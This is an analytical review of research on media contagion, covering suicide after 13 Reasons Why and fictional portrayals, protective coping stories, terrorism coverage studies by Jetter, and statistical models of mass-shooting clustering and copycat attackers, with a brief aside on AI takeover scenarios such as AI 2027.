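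Bridge and his co-authors replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that they had modelled the trend and the season, while Romer had left the season out. They added that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, so boys had someone to identify with. They also cited the other American study as independent support. A separate team did carry out that study, but it counted largely the same deaths.

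The point about trailers creates a new problem for the theory. A trailer presumably contains little of what the critics objected to. If trailers raised suicides as much as the full series did, the explicit scene and the message about seeking help can't have been the main causes of the increase.

In a statement quoted in AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), Netflix pointed out that suicides among girls had also spiked in November 2016 and March 2017, before the series was released.

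*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a study in Ontario found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, an increase of 18%. These results only partly match the American ones. In Ontario, suicides rose about as much among people in their twenties as among teenagers, whereas in the United States they did not rise significantly among people in their twenties.

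The methods used do not match the series either. The method shown was too rare among American teenagers for a time-series analysis, and the increase that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found was largely in another method. Ontario had no increase in the method shown. After celebrity suicides, by contrast, the extra deaths are concentrated in the method the celebrity used.

Romer reexamined the question in 2022 with weekly figures and found no effect after removing seasonal patterns and longer trends. Suicides among teenagers follow the school year and tend to rise between March and April, when the series appeared. Romer is more convincing about what these totals can show, but that doesn't prove the series was harmless. About 150 Americans aged 10 to 17 were dying by suicide each month, and chance alone can move a count of that size by 24 in either direction. An increase of 13%, the average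 after celebrity suicides, would be about 20 deaths and could easily go unnoticed.

Surveys of viewers are inconclusive because their results depend on whom researchers ask. Among fans who had "liked" the series on Facebook and had previously had suicidal thoughts, 59% reported fewer such thoughts after watching and 17% reported more. Among young emergency patients who were already in a crisis and had seen the series, 51% said it had increased their risk of suicide. Guinovart and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of the series, found both good and bad outcomes, and concluded that none of the studies could establish that the series caused them.

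### How much weaker the evidence on fiction is

The 2021 review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues gives a pooled rate ratio of 1.18 for suicides after fictional portrayals (interval 1.09 to 1.27). This figure combines only two studies of young people and *13 Reasons Why*, one American and one Canadian. It is therefore an estimate for one series, and the dispute over that series applies to it too. Although it is higher than the 1.13 for celebrity suicides in the news, it does not show that fiction is more dangerous.

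Niederkrotenthaler led one of the two studies and was one of the two people who rated the risk of bias. Adding the four weaker studies leaves the ratio at 1.18 but widens the interval to 1.00 to 1.40. Of those four, only the German one found an association. For suicide attempts, the two better studies give a ratio of 1.33 with an interval from 0.84 to 2.09, which is compatible with anything from a modest decrease to a doubling. The review found signs that researchers had left null results unpublished.

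An earlier meta-analysis, published in 2019, found no evidence of contagion from fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it mixed laboratory experiments with population studies, and suicides with symptoms of depression. Their criticism is fair, but little evidence remains in their own review once the weaker studies are excluded.

Part of the difficulty is that dramas vary more than news reports do. A news story about a celebrity's suicide nearly always reports the death of someone people admire. The dramas in the review include deaths, attempts, rescues and cliffhangers, sometimes within one study. An American study of 15 soap opera storylines included only two fatal suicide attempts. Averaging the effects of such stories could hide that some are harmful and others protective. Streaming adds another problem because people watch at different times, so there is no single broadcast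 date to measure from.

Fictional suicides may also have a weaker effect than real ones. Domaradzki cites an analysis by Stack in which studies of real suicides were about four times as likely as studies of fictional ones to find a copycat effect. This compares how often studies found an effect, not how many deaths followed, but it is consistent with viewers being less affected by deaths they know to be invented.

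Calling a takeover scenario fiction probably doesn't make it harmless. *Casualty* changed which drug some viewers chose, although they knew the pilot was an actor. There is much weaker evidence that fiction increases the number of suicidal acts. A scenario such as *AI 2027* also falls between fiction and nonfiction, because its characters are invented but its authors offer it as a serious forecast.

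### Stories of people who cope

Niederkrotenthaler and another group of colleagues named the Papageno effect in 2010, in a study of Austrian press reports. They compared the content of the reports with the number of suicides that followed, and linked stories about people who had got through a suicidal crisis to fewer suicides. The study's strength is that it separated reports by content, which most research on the Werther effect does not do. But the stories were not assigned at random, so the weeks or places in which they appeared may have differed in other ways.

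A 2017 hip-hop song by Logic seems to have had a similar effect. Its title was the phone number of the American suicide prevention lifeline (now 988), and it follows a caller who at first wants to die and later wants to live. *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (Harness, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports that calls to the lifeline increased and suicides fell around the time of the song's release. The increase in calls is easy to attribute to the song, because its title gave the number to call. The fall in suicides deserves the same caution as the rise after *13 Reasons Why*, because both come from comparing population totals before and after a release.

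Researchers can ethically run randomized trials of coping stories, but not of harmful ones. Harness and colleagues describe an Austrian trial in which teenagers watched either a video of a 17-year-old explaining how he had found help or an unrelated video. Those who saw the 17-year-old had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and were more willing to seek help. Another Austrian trial used videos of LGBTQ+ people describing how they had overcome difficulties. Viewers became more willing to seek help, and suicidal thoughts decreased slightly among transgender and non-binary participants.

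Not every trial shows that the story caused the change. In an Australian trial, men became more willing to seek help after watching a music video about men's feelings, but so did men who watched part of a documentary about a man learning table tennis. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the music video with an improvement that any pleasant film, or just taking part, could have produced.

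Trials of fictional coping stories are rarer. In one, researchers randomly assigned viewers to a film about a man who overcomes a suicidal crisis, or to one whose main character dies by suicide or of a heart attack. The film about overcoming the crisis increased life satisfaction among viewers who had started with fewer reasons for living. This is encouraging, but life satisfaction after a film is weak evidence of an effect on suicide. All these trials measured feelings or intentions, because suicide is so rare that a trial in the general population would need millions of participants to detect a change in deaths.

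One story can also affect people in opposite ways. Romer describes a survey about the second season of *13 Reasons Why* in which some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched. Viewers who stopped partway did worse, especially if they had been at risk beforehand. The ending may have helped, but people who already felt worse may have been more likely to stop.

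### What makes a story protective

Protective stories show someone in a situation like the viewer's who gets through it, for example by telling a friend or calling a crisis line. Harness and colleagues explain this protective effect through social learning theory, which says that people learn behaviour by watching others. The theory also predicts imitation of suicide, so a story's effect depends on which behaviour it shows. Viewers also have to identify with the person. Harness and colleagues tested five filmed interviews with young adults who had come close to suicide, and viewers asked for more speakers in each film, which would give more of them someone to identify with. The test had only 16 responses and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the films work.

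Making the act look terrible is a different strategy, and the evidence for it is poor. The creators of *13 Reasons Why* showed the death in graphic detail because they believed its painfulness would deter viewers. The *Casualty* episode stressed the damage the drug had done, and a few patients said they had avoided the drug for that reason, but its use among viewers still doubled. A warning gives people a reason not to do something but does not show them what to do instead.

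The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* offers an alternative, but few readers could identify with or imitate the officials who choose it. A frightened reader learns that disaster is avoidable but not how an ordinary person could help avoid it. The distinction between showing a danger and showing good conduct also applies to the positive stories that some researchers use to train AI models.

In 2019, after the criticism of *13 Reasons Why*, the World Health Organization published advice for filmmakers and others working on stage and screen. Guidelines for news and entertainment generally advise against showing the method and recommend encouraging people to seek help and telling them where to find it. In their 2021 review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also recommend portraying characters who have suicidal thoughts, cope with them and do not attempt suicide. They cite the British drama *Hollyoaks*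 as a good example of cooperation. In 2012 its writers changed scripts with advice from the Samaritans, a crisis charity, and viewers could get support online during the relevant episodes.

Netflix began with warnings on three episodes and a website listing sources of help. It added a warning about the whole series more than a month after the release, and removed the suicide scene in July 2019, over two years later. *Casualty* and the German series provide stronger evidence for leaving out such scenes than *13 Reasons Why*, after which the method shown did not become measurably more common.

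## Terrorism: coverage as a reward for attacking

After a celebrity's suicide, the people most at risk are those who were already in distress. Research on terrorism instead considers whether coverage gives organizations a reason to attack. *The Psychological Implications of Media-Covered Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1981) describes terrorists as using deliberately shocking violence to draw attention to their causes and to look like a serious force. If so, reducing coverage of attacks should give them less reason to attack.

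If attackers want an audience, they should also attack less often when the public is watching something else. In *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (2017), the economist Michael Jetter counted an average of 7.9 attacks a day worldwide between 1970 and 2012, but 6.4 during football World Cups. This comparison is weak evidence because it ignores differences between years and covers only 11 tournaments.

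### Picard's criticism and the first tests

For a long time, writers on terrorism claimed that news coverage spreads it, but they did not test the claim. Picard (1986), in *News Coverage as the Contagion of Terrorism*, called such claims "dangerous charges backed by dubious science". Picard (1988), in *Inciting Terrorism*, wrote that no scientific study had established cause and effect. Some scholars had borrowed their conclusions from research on televised violence, and others relied on opinion polls, although the people polled had probably picked up the idea from the same public debate.

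Picard was right about the evidence available at the time, but researchers have since tested contagion properly. Brosius and Weimann, in *The Contagiousness of Mass-Mediated Terrorism*, compared a record of international attacks with coverage on American television and in nine newspapers from several countries. They found partial support for contagion, and American television contributed most.

Later studies tested for "Granger causality", meaning that past coverage improves a forecast of attacks already based on past attacks. A 1992 study found no such relationship, but a 2007 study did. *Can News Draw Blood?* (Beckmann, Dewenter and Thomas, 2017) also found it, measuring coverage as the share of news devoted to terrorism.

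Granger causality tests whether one thing helps forecast another, not whether it causes it. Suppose a terrorist leader releases a video announcing a wave of attacks. Television covers the video and the attacks follow, so coverage predicts attacks even if it did nothing to cause them. If the video instead leads governments to tighten security, heavy coverage will precede fewer attacks, and could wrongly appear to prevent them.

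### Using disasters to isolate the effect of coverage

An ideal experiment would randomly vary how much time television gave to al-Qaeda each evening and count the attacks that followed. Jetter instead used disasters as an instrumental variable, which is an outside influence that changes coverage and has no other connection with the attacks. When an earthquake fills the news, less time is left for terrorism, and the earthquake's timing doesn't depend on terrorist groups' plans.

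Jetter used one-day natural disasters in the United States to estimate how news coverage affected later attacks in 201 countries. On attack days that coincided with such a disaster, the *New York Times* published 0.66 fewer articles mentioning the attacked country than on other attack days, after subtracting the country's usual number. The country then suffered 1.20 fewer attacks over the next week. If the disaster affected the attacks only through the missing articles, each missing article prevented about 1.8 attacks (1.20/0.66). Adjusting for the country, the kind of attack and the date reduces the two differences to about 0.36 articles and almost half an attack, and the estimate to 1.4 attacks per article.

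Jetter applied the same idea to al-Qaeda in *Terrorism and the Media* (2017). The Global Terrorism Database attributes 1,849 attacks to al-Qaeda and its branches from 12 September 2001 to the end of 2015, or about 2.5 a week. To measure coverage, Jetter searched an archive of American television news for items whose headline or summary mentioned the group, its leader or 9/11. These items filled about 5% of the recorded news on NBC. Jetter used the number of people killed by disasters worldwide as an instrument for coverage.

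On NBC, each additional unit of disaster deaths over the previous three days reduced al-Qaeda's share of the news by 0.036 percentage points. The results imply that each unit was also associated with 0.011 fewer attacks over the next week, or about 0.31 fewer attacks for each percentage point of coverage lost. One minute is 3.3% of a 30-minute bulletin, so each additional minute of coverage corresponds to about one more attack.

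The table shows Jetter's estimates for all five networks on the same scale. The last column shows how strongly disasters predict coverage, and researchers usually want a value of at least 10.

| Network | Extra attacks in the next week per minute | 95% interval | Strength of the instrument (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.5 | 0.0 to 2.9 | 11.9 |
| NBC | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.8 | 10.1 |
| CBS | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 5.7 |
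| Fox News | 1.8 | 0.4 to 3.2 | 13.5 |
| ABC | −0.4 | −2.1 to 1.2 | 0.5 |

The agreement between four of the networks is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the networks report much the same news and the same attacks are counted for each. Oddly, disasters displaced al-Qaeda coverage on NBC but not on ABC. When Jetter used only one day from each week, so that the seven-day periods did not overlap, the instrument worked for ABC and failed for CNN. The estimated increase in attacks was then significant for all four networks with a usable instrument, which counts in the study's favour.

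### Problems with the size of the estimate

Multiplying average coverage by the estimated effect implies that American television coverage caused between one and two al-Qaeda attacks a week, depending on the network, or 40% to 80% of the total. More than four-fifths of all the group's attacks took place in Yemen and Iraq, where it was fighting local wars. It is hard to believe that American evening news caused most of them.

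The result seems to depend largely on a few catastrophes. Daily disaster deaths have a standard deviation of 5.07 units and a maximum of 250, so the worst day alone accounts for 250²/(5,224 × 5.07²), or nearly half, of the variance. The paper gives the unit as 10,000 deaths, but that would mean 2.5 million people died in one day. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed roughly 230,000, so the unit is presumably 1,000. If so, the estimated number of attacks per minute doesn't change, but a disaster with 1,000 deaths removed less than a second of al-Qaeda coverage from an NBC bulletin. The worst disaster should have reduced coverage by nine percentage points, although the average was only five percent.

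Because so few disasters influence the result, their timing matters. Al-Qaeda carried out 1.4 attacks a day in 2012, four times its average for the whole period. The main analysis adjusts for the day of the week, the month and attacks in the previous few days, but not for the year. If the worst disasters happened in years with few attacks, few attacks would have followed them regardless of television coverage.

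The results show signs of this problem. Jetter tested whether low coverage merely postpones attacks and concluded that it doesn't, since higher coverage also predicts more attacks several weeks later. But the association doesn't fade over that time. One extra percentage point of coverage on CNN goes with 0.062 more attacks a day over the next week, and with 0.069 more a day between 15 and 60 days later. A single evening's news is unlikely to matter as much after two months as it did the next morning, whereas a difference between quiet and violent years would produce this pattern.

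Jetter also adjusted for election campaigns and the president's party, which roughly separates the years before 2009 from those after. The estimates doubled or tripled, and the instrument became weak for three of the four networks. For NBC, the new estimate implies that coverage caused 3.8 attacks in an average week, more than the 2.5 that took place.

Disasters might also reduce the number of attacks that are recorded. The Global Terrorism Database relies heavily on press reports, so an earthquake that displaces al-Qaeda from television news could also keep small attacks out of the database. Jetter replies that the database's compilers draw on more than a million articles a day, and that disaster deaths do not predict the number of attacks recorded on the same day. That test is too imprecise to rule out the problem. The estimate is 0.006 fewer recorded attacks for each unit of deaths, with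 an interval from about 0.020 fewer to 0.008 more. A shortfall of 0.0016 a day, lasting a week, would be enough to produce the whole NBC estimate.

A disaster can also affect terrorism directly, for example by leaving the government of the country it strikes vulnerable to attack. Jetter notes in the study of 201 countries that using American disasters avoids this problem. The al-Qaeda study uses disasters worldwide, so it does not avoid it. Its estimate would be too low if disasters helped al-Qaeda attack weakened governments, and too high if they disrupted al-Qaeda's operations.

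In the study of 201 countries, Jetter found no significant link between coverage and later attacks when using a full set of adjustments but no instrument. Taken at face value, that estimate implies one extra attack for more than 20 articles, whereas the estimate with the instrument is 1.4 attacks per article. Counting articles that mention a country is a crude measure of terrorism coverage, which tends to hide real effects, but a gap of nearly thirtyfold is still a reason to doubt the instrument.

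The estimate stayed large as Jetter revised the al-Qaeda paper. An intermediate version, *Mediated Terrorism* (2017), added two newspapers and attributed 1.2 to 2.3 attacks a week to average coverage. The published version, *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (2019), attributes 0.2 to 0.3 a day, or about 1.4 to 2.1 a week. It also reports that attacks in Iraq and attacks that take little planning drive the effect. The finding about planning makes a response within a week more plausible, since a group can't bring forward an operation that takes a year to prepare.

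No independent team seems to have repeated the al-Qaeda analysis, although Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, used the same design for American shootings. Jetter has gone further than anyone towards answering Picard, and it is plausible that coverage encourages some attacks, but the figure of one attack per minute of coverage is much too fragile to guide editors.

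### Attackers who cite earlier attackers

Coverage can also lead to imitation, especially among people who attack alone. Nacos, in *Mass-Mediated Terrorist Contagion*, refers to research on copycat attackers who had learned the details of earlier attacks from the news.

Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, trace the influence of a gunman who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in October 2018. The gunman had himself studied the 2011 attacks in Norway. In April 2019, the attacker of a synagogue in California mentioned him five times in a manifesto. An attacker in Bratislava listed him among his "heroes and role models" in 2022, and attackers in Buffalo in 2022 and Minneapolis in 2025 wrote the Pittsburgh gunman's name on their weapons.

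Online admirers help keep the gunman's memory alive. Amman and colleagues asked a monitoring organization to search Telegram channels and groups that promote attacks of this kind. It found his name in 116 original messages and 420 forwarded ones. Mentions rose every October from 2019 to 2024, around the anniversary of the attack. One publication from this network includes a calendar of "saints" with the number of people each had killed. Someone who hopes to join that list can use the earlier attackers as models and see that an attack brings admiration.

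This is good evidence of copycat acts. It does not show media contagion, because Amman and colleagues collected cases in which attackers mentioned the gunman and could not estimate how many attacks would have happened without him. Some of these attackers also named several predecessors, so removing one might have changed little. Amman and colleagues define the terms somewhat differently, with contagion as a rise in attacks lasting about two weeks and copycat effects as lasting months or years. None of the later attacks they describe came within two weeks of the Pittsburgh attack.

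The case study doesn't show how much these men learned from news organizations. They could read one another's statements online, and users of the Telegram channels would have celebrated the gunman even if no newspaper had printed his name. Press restraint probably matters more for people who have not yet found such communities.

### Rules for covering terrorism

In 2017 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a handbook for journalists on covering terrorism. It asks them to take care with rumours, live broadcasts, images of victims and material from the attackers, rather than to stop covering attacks. Some news organizations had already set their own limits. In 2016 the French newspaper *Le Monde* decided to stop publishing photographs of terrorists, to avoid glorifying them after their deaths.

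New Zealand went further after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 and livestreamed the attack. The country's chief censor banned both the video and the gunman's manifesto, which made it a crime to possess or share them. In May, five major news organizations agreed that in covering the trial they would limit reporting of statements promoting white supremacist or terrorist ideology, leave out the manifesto's contents, and not show symbols or gestures the accused might use to send a message from court. They also agreed to send experienced reporters where possible. The accused pleaded guilty in March 2020, so the agreement was never tested in a full trial.

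The evidence on imitation supports these rules better than Jetter's studies do. Jetter measured the amount of coverage and did not compare reports with and without photographs, names or manifestos. Taken literally, the al-Qaeda result supports only reducing the total amount of coverage. None of these rules requires that, and it is the change editors are least likely to accept.

### Journalists' objections

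Many journalists object that terrorism is important news. The Columbia Journalism Review calls it a story the public needs to know about and understand, while acknowledging that terrorists rely on the publicity. This is a strong argument against not covering attacks at all, but a weaker one against the New Zealand rules, which left reporters free to cover the victims, the evidence and the verdict. Jetter also rejects a ban on reporting as incompatible with press freedom, and suggests voluntary guidelines like those for reporting on suicide.

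Editors may also worry that rules drawn up with officials will turn into censorship. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, tries to address this concern in a report that recommends fuller reporting standards that protect editorial independence and the public interest, according to Fire Safety Matters' *RUSI issues report on media coverage of terrorism*. The objection has more weight against the New Zealand censor's ban, which had the force of law, than against the voluntary agreement between the country's news organizations.

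Picard reports the argument that coverage might reduce terrorism by giving excluded groups another way to be heard, making terrorism less glamorous and showing what violence does to people. This is possible, and an average effect like Jetter's could hide such a reduction. But the argument applies mainly to reporting on grievances and victims, which an outlet can do without publishing a manifesto or showing an attack.

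Self-restraint has a commercial cost too. Schmid (2023) points out that terrorist violence attracts large audiences and brings in extra revenue, so an outlet that holds back may lose viewers to one that does not. A joint agreement like New Zealand's reduces this problem among the outlets that sign it, but foreign media and social networks can still publish what the signatories leave out.

People can't recognize or challenge an extremist movement if nobody explains what it believes. A reporter can describe its claims, say what is false in them and report who spread them without reprinting the original text. Amman and colleagues recommend studying the language of people who may be planning violence, and investigators need the original texts, which they can get without newspapers.

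## Mass shootings: clustering, fame and the rule against naming

Mass shooters usually act alone, so there is no organization that could change its strategy in response to the news. Researchers therefore ask, much as they do about suicide, whether publicity for one act leads a few susceptible people to commit another. They have far fewer events to study and no agreed definition of a mass shooting. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, note that the Gun Violence Archive lists 2,669 American mass shootings in less than nine years, while the magazine *Mother Jones* originally listed 118 in nearly 38 years. The archive includes almost any incident in which at least four people are shot. The magazine counts only deadly attacks in public places and excludes robberies and gang violence.

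### A model from earthquake research

An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of further earthquakes, and seismologists describe aftershocks with self-excitation models. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to apply such a model to these attacks. In their version, the expected number of events on day *t* is:

baseline(*t*) + N_secondary × Σ [e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ* − 1)/*T*) − e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/*T*)]

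The sum runs over all earlier events, and *tᵢ* is the day of each one. The baseline is the number of events expected without contagion. Towers and colleagues estimated it from a running average of the data, so it could follow slow changes in the rate. N_secondary is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The expression in brackets spreads those events over the following days, with fewer on each successive day. *T* is the average delay in days.

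They fitted the model to several American datasets and tested whether it explained the dates better than the baseline alone:

| Data | Events | Further events per event (95% interval) | Average delay in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms, 2006–2013 | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) |
| Mass killings without firearms, 2006–2013 | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) |
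| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) |
| Shootings with three or more people shot but at most three killed, 2005–2013 | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

A mass killing here means an incident in which at least four victims were killed. The result was statistically significant for every group except the last, shootings with fewer deaths. Towers and colleagues suggest that these may be too common to cause a sensation, and therefore less contagious. But the estimate for that group, 0.28, is about as high as the others and only more uncertain, so the data don't show that these shootings are less contagious.

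For mass killings with firearms, about 65% of triggered events happen within 14 days (1 − e^(−14/13.2)). One killing therefore directly leads to 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20, further killings in the next fortnight, which is about one for every five. There were 176 such killings in the 2,922 days from 2006 to 2013, an average of 0.84 per fortnight, so the increase is a little under a quarter. Given the interval for N_secondary alone, the number of extra killings could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.37.

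Triggered killings can trigger others. Over the whole chain, each killing leads to 0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + ... = 0.30/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.43 further killings. In the long run, triggered killings would make up 30% of the total, or six to seven a year.

Two published figures are easy to misread. Towers and colleagues write that mass killings with firearms happened every 12.5 days on average, but that figure fits their full sample of 232 mass killings by any means. The 176 with firearms happened every 16.6 days on average. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, describes the increased risk as lasting up to 13 days. In the model, 13 days is the average delay, and about 37% of triggered killings come later.

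The model also includes no data on news coverage. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether the dates show a pattern of contagion "by whatever means". They found no sign that killings close together in time were also close together geographically. One would expect this result if national news spread the idea, but also if some other cause affected the whole country at once.

### Opposite conclusions from the same dates

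In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek reanalysed the 232 killings and found no short-term contagion. They compared the dates of the killings with 500 sets of random dates to see whether the killings were more clustered, particularly within 14 days of each other. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that a 14-day window could not have detected the effect. Their contagion model predicts more killings than chance would produce in the first few days after an attack and fewer after about a week, so the differences nearly cancel out by day 14. The model predicts that 71% of killings would fall within 14 days of the previous one, compared with 69% if they happened at random. The actual figure was 71%, but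 the two predictions differ by only about five killings out of 232, and chance alone can move the count by about 14 in either direction.

They are right about this test, because a null result from a method that would usually miss the effect is weak evidence against it. However, their criticism concerns the timing of the killings and does not address Lankford and Tomek's comparison by public attention, which bears more directly on media contagion.

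Towers and her co-authors then compared the two models using the number of days between killings. They used the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra complexity and on which lower is better. The contagion model scored 260.8, clearly better than the random model's 272.3. It also did better, by 313.3 to 324.9, on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017 that the researchers had not used to fit either model. Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting old data, so this second result is probably the best evidence for short-term clustering.

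The random model assumed a constant rate, while the contagion model had a baseline that could follow slow changes, so some of the contagion model's advantage may come from the baseline. The 2015 test avoided this problem by using the same baseline with and without contagion. In the new data, only 62% of killings fell within 14 days of the previous one, fewer than either model predicted. Contagion should also make the gaps between killings more uneven than chance would, but their variance was 148, compared with about 180 for random events with the same average gap. With 102 killings, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they do not suggest strong clustering.

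### Why attacks can cluster without imitation

In January 2023 a man killed 11 people at a dance hall in Monterey Park, California. Two days later another man killed seven at two farms in Half Moon Bay, in the same state. Both attackers were Asian men over 65, which is unusual for mass shooters. The Trace found no clear evidence that the first attack had inspired the second. The 2019 attacks in El Paso and Dayton, a day apart, also did not appear to be directly linked.

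Random events often come close together. If killings happen independently and 12.5 days apart on average, about 15% of them will be followed by another within two days. People tend to see a pattern in such clusters. Macmillan Learning's *Could Mass Killings Be Contagious?* (2016) gives the example of Londoners in the Second World War, who thought they saw a pattern in where German bombs fell, though a later analysis showed that the bombs had fallen at random.

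Even when shootings cluster more than chance would predict, the cause may not be contagion. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace that outside forces such as economic conditions could influence shootings, and that school shootings happen only when schools are open. Towers and colleagues adjusted for weekdays and seasons where they found them to matter, but causes that researchers haven't thought of could still produce clustering.

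Suppose a country has ten shootings a month for half the year and five a month for the other half, and that no attacker influences another. The average is 7.5 a month. But two-thirds of the shootings happen in the busy half, so the month after a shooting will have about 8.3 on average. A model that assumes a constant background rate will treat the difference as contagion.

This problem affects Boyd and Molyneux's study. Their model made no assumption about how quickly contagion fades, which is an improvement on the 2015 model, but it did assume a constant background rate. They applied it to four databases:

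| Database | Events | Further events per event | Of these, within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The first row would mean that earlier shootings triggered 90% of the shootings in the Brady Campaign's data, which is hard to believe. Boyd and Molyneux attribute the high estimates to long-lasting contagion that the earlier model missed. A background rate that changed over the years would also produce high estimates. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge this weakness for the *Mother Jones* data, in which 40% of the attacks happened in the last five years.

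Mass shootings in the Gun Violence Archive follow a strong seasonal pattern. The data that Jetter and Walker used for their 2018 working paper include more than one shooting a day in June, July and August and fewer than one every two days in January. If a contagion model assumes a constant background rate, the increase each summer will look like contagion.

The last column is also the opposite of what media contagion should produce. Public attacks like those on the *Mother Jones* list receive by far the most national coverage, but they are followed by almost no further attacks within two weeks. Incidents in the Gun Violence Archive are followed by the most, though most of them receive little coverage outside local news. The *Mother Jones* list is too short for a precise estimate, but it does not support the idea that heavy coverage produces a wave of attacks in the following two weeks.

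Changes over time may also explain a more recent result. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, studied 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived directly triggered an average of 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene (interval 0.09 to 0.81), with an average delay of about 20 days. They suggest investigations and trials keep surviving perpetrators in the news longer.

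When Diouane and Silver analysed the years before and after 2000 separately, however, the estimate was 0.10 for the earlier period and 0.25 for the later one. The overall estimate was higher than both, as one would expect if the model had counted a change in the background rate as contagion, and the model did fail a test of fit for the full period. They also allowed only values between 0 and 1 for each effect. Their intervals could never include zero, so an interval above zero is not evidence of contagion.

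Other researchers have found little clustering. In a study by Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson, some types of mass killing seemed to occur at random, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*. According to Diouane and Silver, the follow-up *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion effect but some evidence of a subtle one.

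### Adding news coverage

A better test of media contagion has to measure the coverage itself. Lin, Fei and colleagues (2018) did this in *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* by counting online articles. They found that the heavier the daily coverage after a shooting, the shorter the wait until the next one tended to be, a strong correlation of −0.70.

Their measure makes such a correlation almost inevitable. They counted the articles published between one shooting and the next, and divided by the number of days. Suppose two shootings each lead to 1,000 articles, nearly all in the first week. If the next attack comes after ten days, the measure is 100 articles a day, but if it comes after 100 days, the measure is ten. The coverage was the same and need not have influenced anyone.

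Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, modelled how public mass shootings since 2000 and news coverage of them affected each other. According to The Trace, they measured coverage in more than a dozen major newspapers, several television news programmes and the Associated Press. Shootings had a strong effect on coverage, especially in the first three days, but coverage had little effect on later shootings in the short term. The results also appear to rule out a strong direct effect of one shooting on later ones. Public mass shootings are rare, so the study could have missed a small effect, and it did not test for imitation several years later.

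Jetter and Walker reached the opposite conclusion. In 2018 they compared 912 shootings in the Gun Violence Archive with the share of ABC's evening news devoted to shootings, which averaged 3.7%. As in Jetter's work on terrorism, they used disasters as an instrumental variable, because a disaster takes up airtime that might otherwise go to shootings. They estimated that each percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more shootings in the following week. At that rate, average coverage would explain 55% of all mass shootings.

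An ordinary regression on the same data showed no relationship between coverage and later shootings. Even at the top of its 95% confidence interval, average coverage would explain only about 1% of shootings. Jetter and Walker argue that other factors could hide a real effect, for example if national unrest both increased shootings and took up space in the news. But such factors would have to cancel out a very large effect almost exactly. The instrumental-variable estimate also implies that average coverage explains 96% of the deaths in mass shootings, which is not credible for mentions on one evening programme. Excluding a few days with extreme numbers of disaster deaths changed the estimate little, but the instrument's F-statistic fell from 14.0 to 8.2, below the usual standard for strength.

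The published version, Jetter and Walker (2022), *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, covers deadlier shootings over a longer period and uses different disasters. A blog post about the article, Sex, Drugs and Economics' *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), reports 490 news segments on shootings from 2006 to 2017. The instrument was 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic events in countries where many Americans live. According to the post, an increase of one standard deviation in coverage raised the number of shootings by 73% of a standard deviation, enough to at least double the usual number, and the effect faded after three to four weeks.

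Two different sets of disasters give the same answer, which supports Jetter and Walker's conclusion. However, the new instrument has a possible flaw. The disasters cover 950 days, and 132 of the 158 were earthquakes. If each earthquake counts as one day, the other 26 disasters, which were epidemics and volcanic events, account for more than 800 of those days. The result could then depend on whether a few long periods happened to have fewer shootings for other reasons.

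Walker told The Trace that different samples and methods might explain why the two teams disagree. The method probably matters more, because Jetter and Walker find no link between coverage and shootings in their own data until they apply the instrument. Most of these studies are compatible with a small short-term effect, but not with the very large one that Jetter and Walker report.

### Copycats who wait for years

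Most known copycat attackers acted too late to appear in any of these estimates. Diouane and Silver cite a 2024 study by Adam Lankford and Jason Silva that compared copycat mass shooters with the attackers they took as role models. Nearly 80% of the copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A model with an average delay of 13 days would count nearly all of these attacks as part of the baseline.

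ZME Science's *The dark connection between mass shooters and their deadly copycats* reports that 59% of the copycats in the study attacked in the same country as their role model, and many were the same age as the role model had been. They were also nearly three times more likely to choose a similar type of place. These findings are consistent with copycats identifying with their role models, although some resemblance would exist anyway, since many mass shooters are young men and schools are a common target.

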